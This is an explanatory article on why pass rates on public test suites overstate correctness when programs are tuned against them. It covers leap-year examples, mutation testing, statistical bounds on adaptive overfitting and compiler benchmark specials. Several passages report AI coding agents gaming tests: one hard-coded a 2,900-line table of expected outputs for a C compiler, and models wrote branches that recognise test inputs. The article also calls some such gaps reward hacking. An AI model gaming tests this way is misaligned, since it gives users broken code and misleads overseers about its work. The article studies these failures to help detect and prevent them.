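# How far pass rates on public test suites can be trusted when software is optimised against them

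## Specifications, tests and pass rates

Software developers judge most programs by running them on inputs whose correct outputs they know. A collection of these tests is a test suite, and the share that a program passes is its pass rate. Many suites are public, so someone writing a compiler or a database can download one, run it after every change and keep changing the program until more tests pass. AI systems that write code now do the same, and they produce more code than anyone can review. The final pass rate describes the program's behaviour on the tests, but users will run it on other inputs. The pass rate alone can't distinguish a correct program from one that only does well on the tests.

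A program is correct if it meets its specification, which states in prose or logic what the program must do on every permitted input. A test checks one of those inputs. In *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, a review of 83 studies, Mughal and Bilal (2026) divide a test into an input, the program, its output and a test oracle, which decides whether the output is right. The oracle can be a stored answer, a second program or a logical property. Supplying the oracle is the hard part, because for most real programs nobody knows the right answers in advance. Mughal and Bilal recommend identifying what would justify a verdict, whether a written specification, an independent program, an earlier version or a person's judgement. If the only justification is the current code, the oracle can catch later changes but not existing bugs.

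A public suite is a set of tests that the developer, or an automated search, can see or run while changing the program. A hidden suite tests the same task but is not used to change the program, and graders run it only at the end. Some papers call the public tests "visible" or "validation" tests and the hidden ones "held-out".

### A leap-year function

Mughal and Bilal illustrate their review with a function that decides whether a year is a leap year, which is small enough to work through completely. One possible specification is that, for every whole-number year from 1753 to 9999, the function returns true if the year is divisible by 4, except that a year divisible by 100 must also be divisible by 400. The range starts at 1753 because Britain and its colonies adopted the present calendar in 1752. Allured (2000) sets the same lower limit for the same reason in *leap_check*, a date routine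 on a US weather-service site.

The public suite has six tests. A program should return true for the years 2000, 2020 and 2024, and false for 2019, 2022 and 2023. Three quite different programs pass all six tests.

- The correct rule is `y % 4 == 0 and (y % 100 != 0 or y % 400 == 0)`, where `%` gives the remainder after division.
- The short rule is `y % 4 == 0`, with no century exception. The comp.lang.c FAQ's *Question 20.32* points out that this is accurate from 1901 to 2099, since the only century year in that range is 2000, which was a leap year.
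- The lookup table stores the six public years with their answers and returns false for any other year.

The example also has a hidden suite of eight tests, in which 1996, 2028, 2400 and 2800 should give true and 1997, 2026, 1900 and 2100 should give false. The public–hidden gap is the public pass rate minus the hidden one.

| Program | Public pass rate | Hidden pass rate | Gap (percentage points) | Correct over all 8,247 years |
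|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct rule | 6/6 (100%) | 8/8 (100%) | 0 | 100% |
| Short rule | 6/6 (100%) | 6/8 (75%) | 25 | 99.2% |
| Lookup table | 6/6 (100%) | 4/8 (50%) | 50 | 75.8% |

The hidden suite puts the programs in the right order, but its percentages don't estimate how often each program is right, because a pass rate depends on which inputs someone chose to test. The short rule fails on only 62 of the 8,247 years, and the hidden suite happens to contain two of them. The lookup table contains no rule, yet it passes half the hidden tests because it returns false for unknown years, which is correct for most years. If it had stopped with an error on those years instead, it would have scored zero.

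The lookup table also shows why passing a finite test suite cannot, in general, establish that a program is correct. If a suite omits even one permitted input, someone can write a program that passes every test but gives a wrong answer on that input. Testing every input is rarely practical. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, the computer scientist Dijkstra considered a circuit that multiplied two 27-bit numbers. Each multiplication took tens of microseconds, so trying every pair would have taken more than 10,000 years. He concluded that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence, and that a convincing demonstration of correctness has to use the program's internal structure, which is the idea behind formal proof.

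That slogan is a little too strong. As *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* notes, testing every input proves a program correct when there are few enough inputs to try, and a passed test rules out a bug on the input it used. A computer could check all 8,247 years in a moment, but it would need a trustworthy expected answer for each one. Nobody is going to work those out by hand, so they would come from another program, which would itself need checking.

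### How testers choose a suite

Testers can try only a few inputs, so the choice of inputs matters. ISTQB's *Certified Tester Foundation Level* (2024), the syllabus of an international board that certifies software testers, describes specification-based testing as a way to derive tests without looking at the code. The tester first divides the permitted inputs into classes that the program should treat alike. For leap years, the conditions are divisibility by 4, by 100 and by 400. Three yes-or-no conditions give eight combinations, but only four can occur, because every multiple of 400 is a multiple of 100 and every multiple of 100 is a multiple of 4. The hidden suite above takes two years from each of these four classes. The public suite has none from the class of century years that are not leap years, which is where the short rule fails. Picking years at random would probably not have helped,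 because eight random years would all miss the 62 bad ones about 94% of the time.

The next tests cover boundaries, where programmers often make mistakes. Boundary tests need classes that form an unbroken range, so in the leap-year case they apply to the limits of the permitted years, 1753 and 9999, and their neighbours. ISTQB gives the example of a programmer who writes "x = 10" where the specification has "x ≤ 10". Tests at 10 and 11 both pass, but a test at 9 exposes the error.

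Finally, the tester works out each expected output from the specification. Copying whatever the program currently returns would build its bugs into the oracle.

This all assumes that one member of a class can represent the rest. That is reasonable when the program's author was trying to implement the rule, but it fails for the lookup table, which gets one of 2024 and 2028 right and the other wrong, although both belong to the same class. A suite that tests honestly written code reasonably well can therefore be much less informative about code that someone has fitted to the suite.

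The alternative is to choose tests by the code they execute. Statement coverage is the share of a program's executable statements that at least one test runs. Branch coverage is the share of branches that the tests take, counting the true and false outcomes of each decision separately. Coverage is easy to compute and useful for finding code that no test has run. But the short rule is a single line with no branches, so testing any one year gives it full coverage on both measures. ISTQB calls such a bug a defect of omission. The programmer left out a requirement, so no unexecuted line reveals it. Tests also count towards coverage even if nobody checks their results, which is why Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues (2021), in *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?*, call coverage "easily fooled".

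Mutation testing goes further by making small changes to the program, such as swapping an operator, and running the suite on each altered copy, or mutant. A test kills a mutant if it gives a different result on the mutant than on the original program. The mutation score is the share of mutants killed, excluding those that behave identically to the original. If the program uses the correct rule, replacing the condition `y % 100 != 0` with "true" produces the short rule. This mutant passes all six public tests, so the developer can see that the suite needs another test, such as 1900. If the program uses the short rule to begin with, the six tests kill every mutant that reverses the comparison or changes the 4 to another whole number. A developer who forgot the century exception therefore gets a near-perfect score instead of a useful warning.

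For code written by people, there is good evidence that killing mutants is worthwhile. Petrović and colleagues studied almost 15 million mutants at Google and found that mutants were coupled with real faults. At the changes that had introduced past high-priority bugs, the mutation tool would have reported a surviving mutant that the later fix's tests killed. The results for AI-written code look worse. In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026) collected 6,066 faulty programs written by five language models and had a model write the tests. They then drew suites that reached as much statement coverage, branch coverage or mutation score as the pool of tests allowed. These suites made the faulty program's output differ from the correct output for 32.9%, 38.9% and 32.2% of the faults respectively, but detected only about 1–2%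 of the faults because the model-written oracles mostly accepted the wrong output. Hiding the code from the model and giving it the task description helped somewhat, by around 6.6% on average. The researchers had discarded 43,272 easy faults to keep only hard ones, so the low figures do not describe bugs in general. They do show that a suite can reach the highest coverage or mutation score its pool allows and still have mostly wrong expected outputs.

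Both measures are also unaffected by how the developer got the program to pass. A developer who tuned a program to the suite for a month gets the same coverage figure as one who wrote identical code from the specification and ran the suite once.

### The search loop

In its general form, that tuning is a search loop that changes the program, scores the new version on the public suite, keeps whichever version scores higher and repeats.

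A programmer running the loop by hand reads a failing test, makes an educated guess at the cause, edits the code and runs the suite again. An evolutionary program keeps a population of candidate programs and changes them without diagnosing failures, either by editing them at random or by splicing parts of them together. It then scores them all and builds the next generation from the high scorers.

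An AI coding agent is a language model that can edit files and run commands, and it can read both the specification and the test output. In *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025) built a loop in which such a model repairs bugs in real Python projects, using tests that a model had written from the bug report. In each of up to 15 rounds, the model edits the code, or edits the test if it judges the test to be at fault. The loop keeps the new version of the code and test if it improves a score with three equally weighted parts: whether the test fails on the old code, whether it passes on the new code, and what share of the changed lines it runs.

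Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, put a second loop around the agent to decide which version it should work on next. One of their strategies branches out from the highest-scoring version so far. Two others revise a single version repeatedly; one returns the last version and the other returns the highest-scoring one.

A programmer or an agent, unlike an evolutionary program, can consult the specification when proposing a change. But a loop that selects changes by pass rate alone doesn't use the specification at the selection step, however capable the proposer is. The leap-year function shows how this can make code less correct. Suppose the first version is `y % 4 == 0 and y % 100 != 0`, which wrongly rejects 2000, 2400 and every later multiple of 400. It passes five of the six public tests and is wrong on 20 of the 8,247 years. Deleting the second condition repairs the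 failing test. The public pass rate rises from 83% to 100%, but the hidden pass rate stays at 75% and the number of wrong years rises from 20 to 62. Adding the missing exception for multiples of 400 would also have scored 100%, so the public pass rate doesn't distinguish this correct fix from the deletion, which is the smaller edit.

### Why a program fails a hidden test

A program can pass every public test and then fail a hidden one for at least four reasons, which call for different remedies. Such a result may raise suspicion of cheating, but it does not establish it.

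A program that passes the public tests may still contain an ordinary bug that they miss. A programmer who never knew about the century exception writes the short rule, runs the six tests, sees them pass and stops. The tests missed the mistake but did not cause it. This happens to careful people too. The change log of Allured's routine shows that the full leap-year rule was added six weeks after the first version. Gao (2026), in *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, describes a less obvious case from Django, a widely used Python web framework. The task was to fix an explicit "flush" command, which pushes buffered text out to its destination. An AI model's patch flushed on every write and left the explicit command useless. The official test writes some text, flushes, writes again and then checks that a flush occurred at some point. The patch passed because the writes themselves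 had triggered a flush.

Tests can also shape the mistake without anyone intending it, as when the loop above deleted a condition to get the year 2000 right. The resulting rule is identical to the one the ignorant programmer wrote, so only the edit history distinguishes the two cases. Test overfitting means that a program passes the tests used to shape it but fails other tests of the same specification, whatever the cause. Zhao and colleagues found a common unintended form in database programs. Agents wrote separate code for each query feature. Their programs passed every public test, each of which covered one feature, but only 35% of the hidden tests, which combined features.

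Test gaming is a kind of test overfitting in which the program recognises the tests or their settings and treats them specially. In its purest form, the program looks up the expected outputs in a table. Zhao and colleagues found a case in which an agent was asked to write a C compiler. The agent used an existing compiler to compute the expected outputs of the public test programs and stored them in a 2,900-line table. Its program passed 97% of the public tests and none of the hidden ones. Unlike the other types of failure, test gaming is usually obvious from the code.

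The expected answers in hidden tests can also be wrong, sometimes because they were copied from a program with the same mistake. Microsoft's *Excel incorrectly assumes that the year 1900 is a leap year* traces that error to Lotus 1-2-3, an older spreadsheet whose date system Excel adopted. If a tester took the hidden answers from Excel, the expected answer for 1900 would be true. The correct rule and the short rule would then each pass seven of the eight hidden tests, so one wrong answer would give them the same pass rate.

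A hidden test can also require something that the specification leaves out. A historian might reasonably expect a leap-year function to return true for 1700, because Britain still used the Julian calendar then, but 1700 is outside the permitted range and no reader of the specification could know what to return. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) rejects the usual assumption that every system has a single true oracle, since engineers and users can disagree about what the system should do.

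Separating these causes of a measured gap requires examining the failures. Ahmed and colleagues did not try to separate weak patches from weak tests, because that would have taken extensive manual study. Zhao and colleagues built their hidden tests to add no new requirements, which should remove most of the unfair ones, and they call the whole remaining gap "reward hacking". That term is too strong for much of what they found, because when they inspected the programs, deliberate exploits were rare and far more failures came from features that did not work together or from edge cases the agents had missed.

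## The mathematics of selecting against a fixed test suite

If someone runs many candidate programs on one suite and keeps the highest scorer, its pass rate will probably overstate how well it works, even if nobody who wrote the candidates has seen any of the tests. Letting each result influence the next candidate can inflate the pass rate much more. Statisticians worked out both effects for machine learning, where researchers score competing models on shared test data. Their results carry over to software if the tests are a random sample of the inputs users will supply, which is rarely true of hand-written suites.

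### Picking the best of many candidates

Suppose that k candidate programs are equally good, and that each gives the right answer on a share p of real inputs. Someone draws N of those inputs at random as tests. The luck of the draw scatters the candidates' pass rates around p with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/N). The chance that one candidate scores more than t standard deviations above p is roughly e^(−t²/2) at most. The chance that at least one of the k does so is at most k times as large, and k·e^(−t²/2) drops below 1 only when t exceeds √(2 ln k). So the winner's pass rate will usually exceed its true rate by no more than

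√(2p(1 − p) ln k / N).

With p = 0.7, N = 100 and k = 1,000, this comes to √(2 × 0.7 × 0.3 × 6.91 / 100), or about 17 percentage points. A program that is right 70% of the time could therefore show a pass rate of up to 87%. The 17-point excess is close to an upper limit, and the average excess is about 14 points if the candidates fail independently. On a fresh suite, the selected program would average 70%.

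The number of candidates has surprisingly little effect on the ceiling, because it enters through a logarithm. A million candidates would raise the ceiling only from 17 points to 24. Adding tests lowers it, but slowly, and it takes 10,000 tests to bring the ceiling for 1,000 candidates down to 1.7 points. Machine-learning test sets are typically at least that large, which is why *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) finds little cause for concern when researchers design all their models before scoring any of them.

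Real candidates are rarely equally good or independent. If they share most of their code, they fail many of the same tests and the inflation shrinks. If some are better than others, part of the winner's lead is real, although its pass rate is still too high on average. Picking the top score rewards luck as well as quality, even when nobody has tried to fool the tests. This is a mild case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

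### When each result shapes the next candidate

A search loop violates the calculation's assumption that candidates don't depend on the tests. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains that a model built using earlier test scores is no longer independent of the test data, so the usual statistical guarantees no longer apply.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, show how a contestant in a machine-learning competition can raise a score without learning anything about the task. The contestant has to guess thousands of yes-or-no labels and sees only an overall score for each attempt. The contestant submits k random lists of guesses, keeps those that score above 50%, and takes a majority vote of the kept lists on each label. Each kept list is slightly better than chance on the scored labels, and the vote combines these small advantages. With N scored labels, the final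 score rises by an amount of order √(k/N). For 1,000 submissions and 4,000 scored labels, the gain is about 11 percentage points, compared with about 3 for the best single random list. On labels that did not count towards the score, the final list is still right only half the time.

The same thing can happen to an analyst who isn't trying to cheat. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment with 20,000 examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a randomly assigned label, so that no method could truly do better than 50%. The researchers used half the examples as training data and kept the other half as a holdout for checking results. They looked for attributes that seemed to predict the label in the training data, discarded those that the holdout did not confirm, and combined 500 of the rest into a classifier.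 It scored over 63% on the holdout because they had already used the holdout to choose the attributes.

### Two ways to ration the feedback

Dwork and colleagues' remedy is the reusable holdout. Analysts may do anything they like with the training data, but they learn about the holdout only through an algorithm called Thresholdout. It has a tolerance T, a noise level and a budget. For each model that an analyst submits, the algorithm takes these steps:

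1. Compute the model's accuracy on the training data and on the holdout.
2. Check whether the two differ by more than T, after adding some random noise to T.
3. If they don't, return the training accuracy. The analyst learns only that the two figures roughly agree.
4. If they do, return the holdout accuracy with fresh noise added, and take one from the budget.
5. Stop answering when the budget runs out.

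The noise keeps any single holdout example from having much influence on the answers. The idea comes from differential privacy, which protects individuals' records in published statistics. Dwork and colleagues prove that the number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as the number of overfitted models grows more slowly than the square of that size. When they repeated the random-label experiment with T set to 4 points, the overfitting to the holdout essentially disappeared. This result is empirical, because the proof requires higher settings than they used. For software, the public suite would be the training data and the hidden suite the holdout. Developers whose programs do equally well on both could keep querying the hidden suite for a very long time.

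Blum and Hardt designed their algorithm, the Ladder, for leaderboards, which need to be accurate only about the best submission so far. It has a step size and remembers the best score it has published:

1. Score the new submission on the hidden labels.
2. If it beats the remembered score by more than one step, round it to the nearest step, publish it and remember it.
3. Otherwise, publish the remembered score again.

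With a step of 1 point and a published best of 70%, a submission that scores 70.6% gets the answer "70%", and one that scores 71.3% gets "71%". Almost all the random lists in the voting attack would get the same answer, so the contestant could not tell which ones to keep.

The proof counts the possible sequences of feedback a contestant could have received. With a 1-point step, the published score can rise at most about 100 times, so a short record of when it rose and to what value describes the whole exchange. Few such records are possible, so there are few submissions the contestant could have ended up making. The error is at most of order (ln(kN)/N)^(1/3) after k submissions, whereas the voting attack can produce an error of order √(k/N) on a leaderboard that publishes every score. Blum and Hardt also give a version that needs no step size, because it requires improvements to exceed the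 statistical noise in the difference between two submissions. They ran it on 1,785 submissions to a contest on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, and the rankings barely changed. Extra accounts weaken the protection, since each gets its own feedback. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the amount of test data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

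### A loop that keeps the better program

Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, applies this way of counting to search loops. In his model, each round reveals only whether the new program scored at least as well as the current one. After k rounds there are 2^k possible sequences of answers, and each one leads the search to a particular program. Before drawing any tests, someone could in principle list every program that the search might reach, so the argument for blind selection applies to the whole list. Blind selection among k candidates gives a term in ln k, but this list has about 2^k entries, and ln(2^k) is proportional to k, so the possible inflation is of order √(k/N).

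The difference is large. The table gives the approximate number of random tests needed to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that no candidate's pass rate overstates its true rate by more than 10 percentage points.

| Candidates tried | Tests needed if all are fixed in advance | Tests needed if each yes or no shapes the next |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 265 | 530 |
| 100 | 380 | 3,650 |
| 1,000 | 495 | 34,800 |

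These figures are for the worst possible search, and an ordinary one would do much less harm. But most loops receive far more than one bit per round. Gallego calculates that if each of ten rounds returns three full-precision measurements, the number of tests needed rises from 530 to about 67,000. A loop receives even more information from a log that shows every failing input with its expected output.

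Gallego proves that a search can reach the √(k/N) rate, on the assumption that programs can recognise tests. Suppose a program can sort its inputs into m groups that are equally common in real use, for example by hashing them, and can perform a little better or worse in any group its author chooses. The search pairs up the groups and, for each pair, submits a program that does better in one group and worse in the other. The harness compares this program with a neutral one, and the result shows which group contains more of the N tests. The final program does better in the group with more tests in every pair and worse in the other. In real use the gains and losses cancel exactly, so it is no better than the neutral program. On the suite, its expected score is higher by at least (σ/8)√(m/N), where σ is the size of the shift within a group.

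This takes only m/2 comparisons. With 48 tests, 12 groups and the largest shift the model allows, six yes-or-no answers guarantee an expected inflation of at least about 3 points on a 100-point scale. In Gallego's simulations, the inflation was 14 points. He checked the proofs by computer in the language Lean, taking two standard inequalities as given. The proof compares every program with the same neutral one, whereas a real loop that strictly keeps the better program compares each new one with the current best. A harness that reports scores allows either comparison.

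A program can recognise a test with a single `if` statement. Gallego reports that language models wrote such branches, without any prompting to cheat, when he had them speed up graphics-processor code. He also gives a bound for programs that recognise inputs only by exact value. If the tests are drawn from a huge range in which no value is likely, a program with branches for a few guessed values gains almost nothing. Drawing tests this way can protect a hidden suite, but not a public one, whose inputs a developer can copy. The bound also doesn't cover programs that recognise broad ranges of inputs.

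### Accepting the first program that passes

Developers often use a suite as a filter, accepting a program only if it passes every test. What matters then is how likely an accepted program is to be correct. Let p now stand for the chance that a candidate is correct, and f for the chance that a wrong candidate passes. If correct programs always pass, then

P(correct | passes) = p / (p + (1 − p)f).

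Suppose wrong programs pass a suite 5% of the time, so f = 0.05. If p = 0.2, then 1,000 candidates include 200 correct programs and 800 wrong ones, of which 40 pass. An accepted program is correct with probability 200/240, or 83%. If p = 0.01, there are 10 correct programs and 990 wrong ones, of which about 50 pass, and the probability falls to 17%. A pass on the same suite is therefore much weaker evidence of correctness when correct candidates are rare.

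Generating candidates until one passes does not change the probability that a passing program is correct. Each draw has the same chance p of giving a correct program and the same chance (1 − p)f of giving a wrong one that passes, so the first program to pass is equally likely to be correct whether it was the first draw or the hundredth. In the second example, one draw produces a passing program about 6% of the time and 100 draws almost always produce at least one, but 83% of those passing programs are wrong. Better tests that cut f to 0.005 would raise the probability of correctness from 17% to 67%.

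The value of f also depends on where the wrong programs come from. When a loop edits a program until the tests pass, any wrong programs it produces will tend to be ones that pass. In Ahmed and colleagues' experiment with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 229 patches passed the model-written tests at the first attempt, and 78% of them also passed the hidden tests. Another 22 passed the model-written tests only after the loop had revised the code or the tests, and 8 of those (36%) passed the hidden tests.

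*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured the effect on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python exercises. It used each exercise's original tests as the filter and a much larger suite to check whether the accepted programs were correct. Weaker models produced more wrong programs that passed the filter. Contrary to some researchers' hopes at the time, several of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, a strong model of that year, even by retrying without limit until a program passed. A subset of exercises with poor tests caused most of the problem.

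Repeated attempts are worse than the formula implies, because exercises differ in difficulty. The easy ones yield a correct program within a few tries, so an exercise that is still unsolved is probably hard and has a lower p. Stroebl and colleagues fitted a simple model to the results of Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, on HumanEval. In it, 58% of exercises are easy, with an 87% chance of a correct program per attempt. The rest are hard, with a 13% chance, and a quarter of wrong programs pass the tests. A program accepted at the first attempt is then correct 84% of the time. That falls to 58% at the second attempt and 42% at the third, and eventually levels off at 37%. If accepting a wrong program does as much harm as accepting a correct one does good, a third attempt does more harm than good on average. In their experiments, when the harm was set at four times the benefit, the best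 number of attempts was at most five for all four models compared.

### Evidence from reused machine-learning test sets

Researchers had tuned image classifiers against the same few test sets for almost a decade, so any serious damage from adaptive selection should have shown up there. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two standard collections of labelled images, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11–14% on ImageNet and 3–15% on CIFAR-10, as summarised by Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*. But the ranking of the models hardly changed, and each point gained on an old test set went with a gain of more than a point on the new one. With adaptive overfitting, later gains on the old test sets should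 have partly vanished on the new ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that accuracy fell because the new images were slightly harder.

Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) then looked at over a hundred Kaggle competitions, in which contestants repeatedly checked their progress against a public leaderboard while a separate test set, used once, decided the final ranking. They compared the two rankings and found little sign of substantial overfitting. Specialists had not expected this, and *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) records that its authors were "deeply surprised".

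Fregonara and colleagues measured the inflation by training 36,000 models on five tasks. They chose each model's settings, such as its learning rate, either on separate validation data or on the test set itself. Choosing on the test set raised reported accuracy by an average of 0.08 to 2.8 points, depending on the model and task, but the top-ranked model stayed the same on every task. The inflation was smallest on CIFAR-10, which had by far the most data, and largest on the task with the least, as the formula for blind selection predicts. The experiment tested only blind selection, because the researchers drew 30 random settings at a time and no result influenced a later choice. They warn that methods which learn from earlier results could produce larger gaps.

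Classifiers have held up so well for several plausible reasons. Blum and Hardt point out that researchers who only check whether a new model clearly beats the previous best are, in effect, applying the Ladder to their own work. Another reason, given in the title of *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), is that similar models make similar mistakes, so a thousand of them amount to far fewer independent tries. Having many possible labels also helps, according to theoretical work cited in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025).

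Programs tuned to a public suite lack much of this protection. Many suites have hundreds of tests, while a standard image test set has ten thousand or more. A developer or agent can usually see the failing input and the expected output, but a Kaggle contestant sees only a score. Probably the biggest difference is that a programmer can fix one wrong answer with one line and leave everything else alone, whereas adjusting a classifier's learning rate affects its behaviour on every image. The record of image classifiers is therefore weak evidence that software test suites will remain equally reliable.

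Short programs are an exception, because they are too short to store many answers. There are at most 2^b programs of b bits, so the counting argument can cover all of them at once, however the search chose among them. If a program of b bits passes N random tests, then with 95% confidence it is wrong on at most a share (b ln 2 + 3)/N of inputs. A ten-character leap-year rule takes up 80 bits, so if it passed 1,000 randomly chosen years, it would be wrong on at most 6% of all years. The 2,900-line answer table in the fake C compiler would take up over 900,000 bits at 40 characters a line. For any program that long, including a genuine compiler, the bound is above 100%, and therefore useless, with fewer than about 640,000 tests.

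### Tests that nobody drew at random

All these bounds on inflation assume that the tests are a random sample of real use. Hand-written suites are not random samples, as the leap-year tests showed, although carefully chosen inputs can find more bugs than a random sample of the same size. Gallego notes that his own benchmarks also break the assumption. They use three fixed configurations per task, and a program that recognises all three can inflate its score by up to the full scale.

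Pass rates are least reliable when the suite leaves some kinds of input untested. Suppose that 30% of real inputs are of kinds that the suite never tests. A program that is perfect on the other 70% will pass every test, but its true rate of correct answers could be anything from 70% to 100%. Adding a thousand tests of the kinds it already covers would not narrow that range. In practice, the untested share is unknown and varies from user to user. For example, a leap-year rule that omits the century exception rarely gives a wrong answer, but it does so every time for someone processing records from 1900.

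An attempt to reproduce a sample can still produce a different one. The new ImageNet test set was built by carefully repeating the original procedure, yet accuracy fell by 11–14%, several times the largest inflation that Fregonara and colleagues got by tuning on the test set. A software suite written from its authors' sense of what matters has no sampling procedure to repeat, so the gap between its tests and real use could easily be larger.

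## Manual tuning to published benchmarks and conformance suites

Engineers ran search loops by hand against two kinds of public target long before AI agents did. Speed benchmarks are programs that every manufacturer compiles and times, and conformance suites are shared sets of tests meant to show that any implementation follows a standard. Only conformance suites give a pass rate, but tuning to speed benchmarks is much better documented and raises the same question of whether a gain on public programs carries over to other people's. An optimisation that speeds up only one benchmark is usually just useless to customers, while code that is right only on the tests gives them wrong answers.

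### How compilers beat SPEC's programs

Most of the evidence on speed benchmarks comes from the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), a non-profit whose members include rival computer makers. SPEC distributes a suite of programs as source code. A manufacturer compiles them, runs them on its own machine and reports how many times faster each one ran than on an old reference machine. The overall score is the geometric mean of these ratios, so a large enough gain on one program raises it.

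SPEC's first suite, SPEC89, included matrix300, which multiplies 300 by 300 matrices. Each matrix takes up 720,000 bytes, and at the time a 128-kilobyte cache was huge. A cache is small, fast memory that lets the processor avoid waiting for main memory. A straightforward program reads the whole second matrix for each of the 300 rows of the first, so it fetches 27 million numbers from main memory. Cache blocking splits the matrices into tiles that fit in the cache. With 50 by 50 tiles, the processor uses each tile for 50 rows before fetching it again, which reduces the fetches to 540,000.

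A preprocessor from the firm Kuck & Associates made this change automatically, and matrix300 sped up far more than ordinary programs did. John Mashey, one of SPEC's founders, did not regard this as cheating. He argued in *gcc as benchmark?* (1995) that cache blocking was an important general technique and that matrix300 was too easy a target for it. The gain carried over to other programs that work through large matrices, but most programs don't do that kind of work.

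The next case is harder to defend. SPEC92 included eqntott, a program that turns logical equations into truth tables. Weicker (1995), in *An Example of Benchmark Obsolescence*, reports that it spent 79–85% of its time in one tiny function. The function walks along two rows of 16-bit numbers, treats every 2 as a 0, and stops at the first place where the rows differ. Compiler writers found several ways to speed it up:

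- They unrolled the loop, which means copying its body several times so that the compiler has a longer stretch of code to optimise.
- They had the compiler insert the statement `if (aa == bb) continue;`. Placed straight after the two numbers are loaded, it settles a matching pair with one comparison instead of three.
- They loaded 32 or 64 bits at a time and kept the extra numbers for later rounds, so one load could do the work of four.

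All of this can be correct, but the last trick helps only programs that step through arrays of short numbers, which few programs spend most of their time doing. Mashey put the gain at about 20% on the overall integer score. That score was the geometric mean of six programs' results, so eqntott alone must have run about three times as fast (1.2 to the sixth power is 2.99). Since other code took up 15–21% of eqntott's running time, the function itself must have become roughly five or six times faster.

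Cliff Click, a compiler engineer whose reply Mashey quotes, disagreed in part. He pointed out that loading several short numbers at once is the right thing to do in an image filter, for example. But a general version of this optimisation is hard to build, so compilers tended to apply it only where they recognised code very close to eqntott's.

Intel's compiler implemented the trick incorrectly. According to Click, the compiled code could leave the loop too early but still printed the right answer on SPEC's input, and Intel's own quality checks missed the fault. Mashey noted that people were calling it a "10% bug" because a correct but slower version would have kept about half the gain. SPEC checked the output, so this was test overfitting in the full sense.

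SPEC could not easily have made the check stricter. It had wanted to include timberwolf, a program that lays out computer chips, but about ten systems produced two or three different valid layouts between them, because the program made yes-or-no decisions that depended on the last digit of a calculation. After much effort, SPEC gave up on finding a version it could check.

### Telling a general optimisation from a special one

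Mashey ranked tuning practices from sensible to dishonest. Using a benchmark to find weaknesses in a compiler is good practice, and everyone does it. A trick for Dhrystone falls further along the scale. This small benchmark spent much of its time copying a 30-character string, and one compiler padded the string to 32 characters, aligned it in memory and copied it with four instructions, which raised the score 30–40% above the expected level. Real programs rarely copy a string whose length and position the compiler knows in advance. Near the dishonest end, a Fortran compiler searched the source code for the word "DONGARRA". If it found the name, it treated the program as LINPACK, the benchmark associated with the mathematician Jack Dongarra, and emitted perfect code. Mashey ranked optimisations that broke other programs as the worst.

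Weicker, who represented Siemens Nixdorf at SPEC, thought that neither an unusually high score nor code that looks hand-written proves misconduct. He proposed asking whether the optimisation generates correct code for every other program, and whether it also speeds up programs similar but not identical to the benchmark. A tester can check this by writing a near-copy of the benchmark and examining how the compiler handles it. Christopher Glaeser of Nullstone published several such near-copies of eqntott, which served the same purpose as a hidden test suite.

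### The Intel results of 2022 and 2023

Nearly thirty years after eqntott, SPEC ruled against another Intel compiler. The case concerned xalancbmk, a program in the CPU 2017 suite that converts XML documents into HTML and other formats (SPEC's *523.xalancbmk_r*). In February 2024 SPEC added a note to the affected results, saying that the compiler used "a priori knowledge of the SPEC code and dataset" to make a transformation with "narrow applicability". ServeTheHome's *Over 2000 SPEC CPU 2017 Results Flagged for Compiler Optimization* (2024) reproduces the note. SPEC did not describe the transformation, so outsiders can't judge how narrow it was or whether similar code elsewhere would have benefited.

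Tom's Hardware's *Industry group invalidates 2,600 official Intel CPU benchmarks* reports more than 2,600 flagged results and says the affected compiler versions are 2022.0 to 2023.0. "Invalidates" is a little strong, because SPEC left the old results in its database for historical reference, though it refused to publish any more that used the optimisation.

TechRadar's *SPEC invalidates thousands of benchmark results* cites an estimate by the news site Phoronix that the optimisation could add 9% to the integer speed score and about 4% to the throughput score, which comes from running many copies at once. Each score averages results from ten programs, so if the whole gain came from xalancbmk, that program must have run about 2.4 times as fast in the speed test and 1.5 times as fast in the throughput test.

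ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example* compares a flagged result with one from a newer Intel processor, which had nearly identical cores and a higher clock speed but was tested using a compiler without the optimisation. The newer machine scored higher on nine of the ten tests but much lower on xalancbmk. The servers came from different makers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the compiler's effect, but it is hard to think of another reason for a drop on that one program.

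### SPEC's rule on benchmark specials

SPEC (2026) released a new suite, CPU 2026, on 5 May. SPEC's rules ban "benchmark specials", performance methods tuned so narrowly to a SPEC program that they do not reasonably apply to independently written, real-world code. Two tests are meant to be objective.

Test A identifies optimisations made specifically for SPEC benchmarks. A method fails if anyone shows that it reacts to SPEC-specific information such as a name or file path, that the compiler contains parts of a SPEC program or its input or output files, or that the method depends on information that could only have come from a SPEC benchmark before compilation.

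To clear a method under Test B, its defenders must find at least one independently written piece of a real program on which the method takes effect and gives a speedup of more than 1.75%, measured by comparing the median of 10 runs with the method on and off. They may not alter the program to resemble SPEC's code, and SPEC must be able to review its source.

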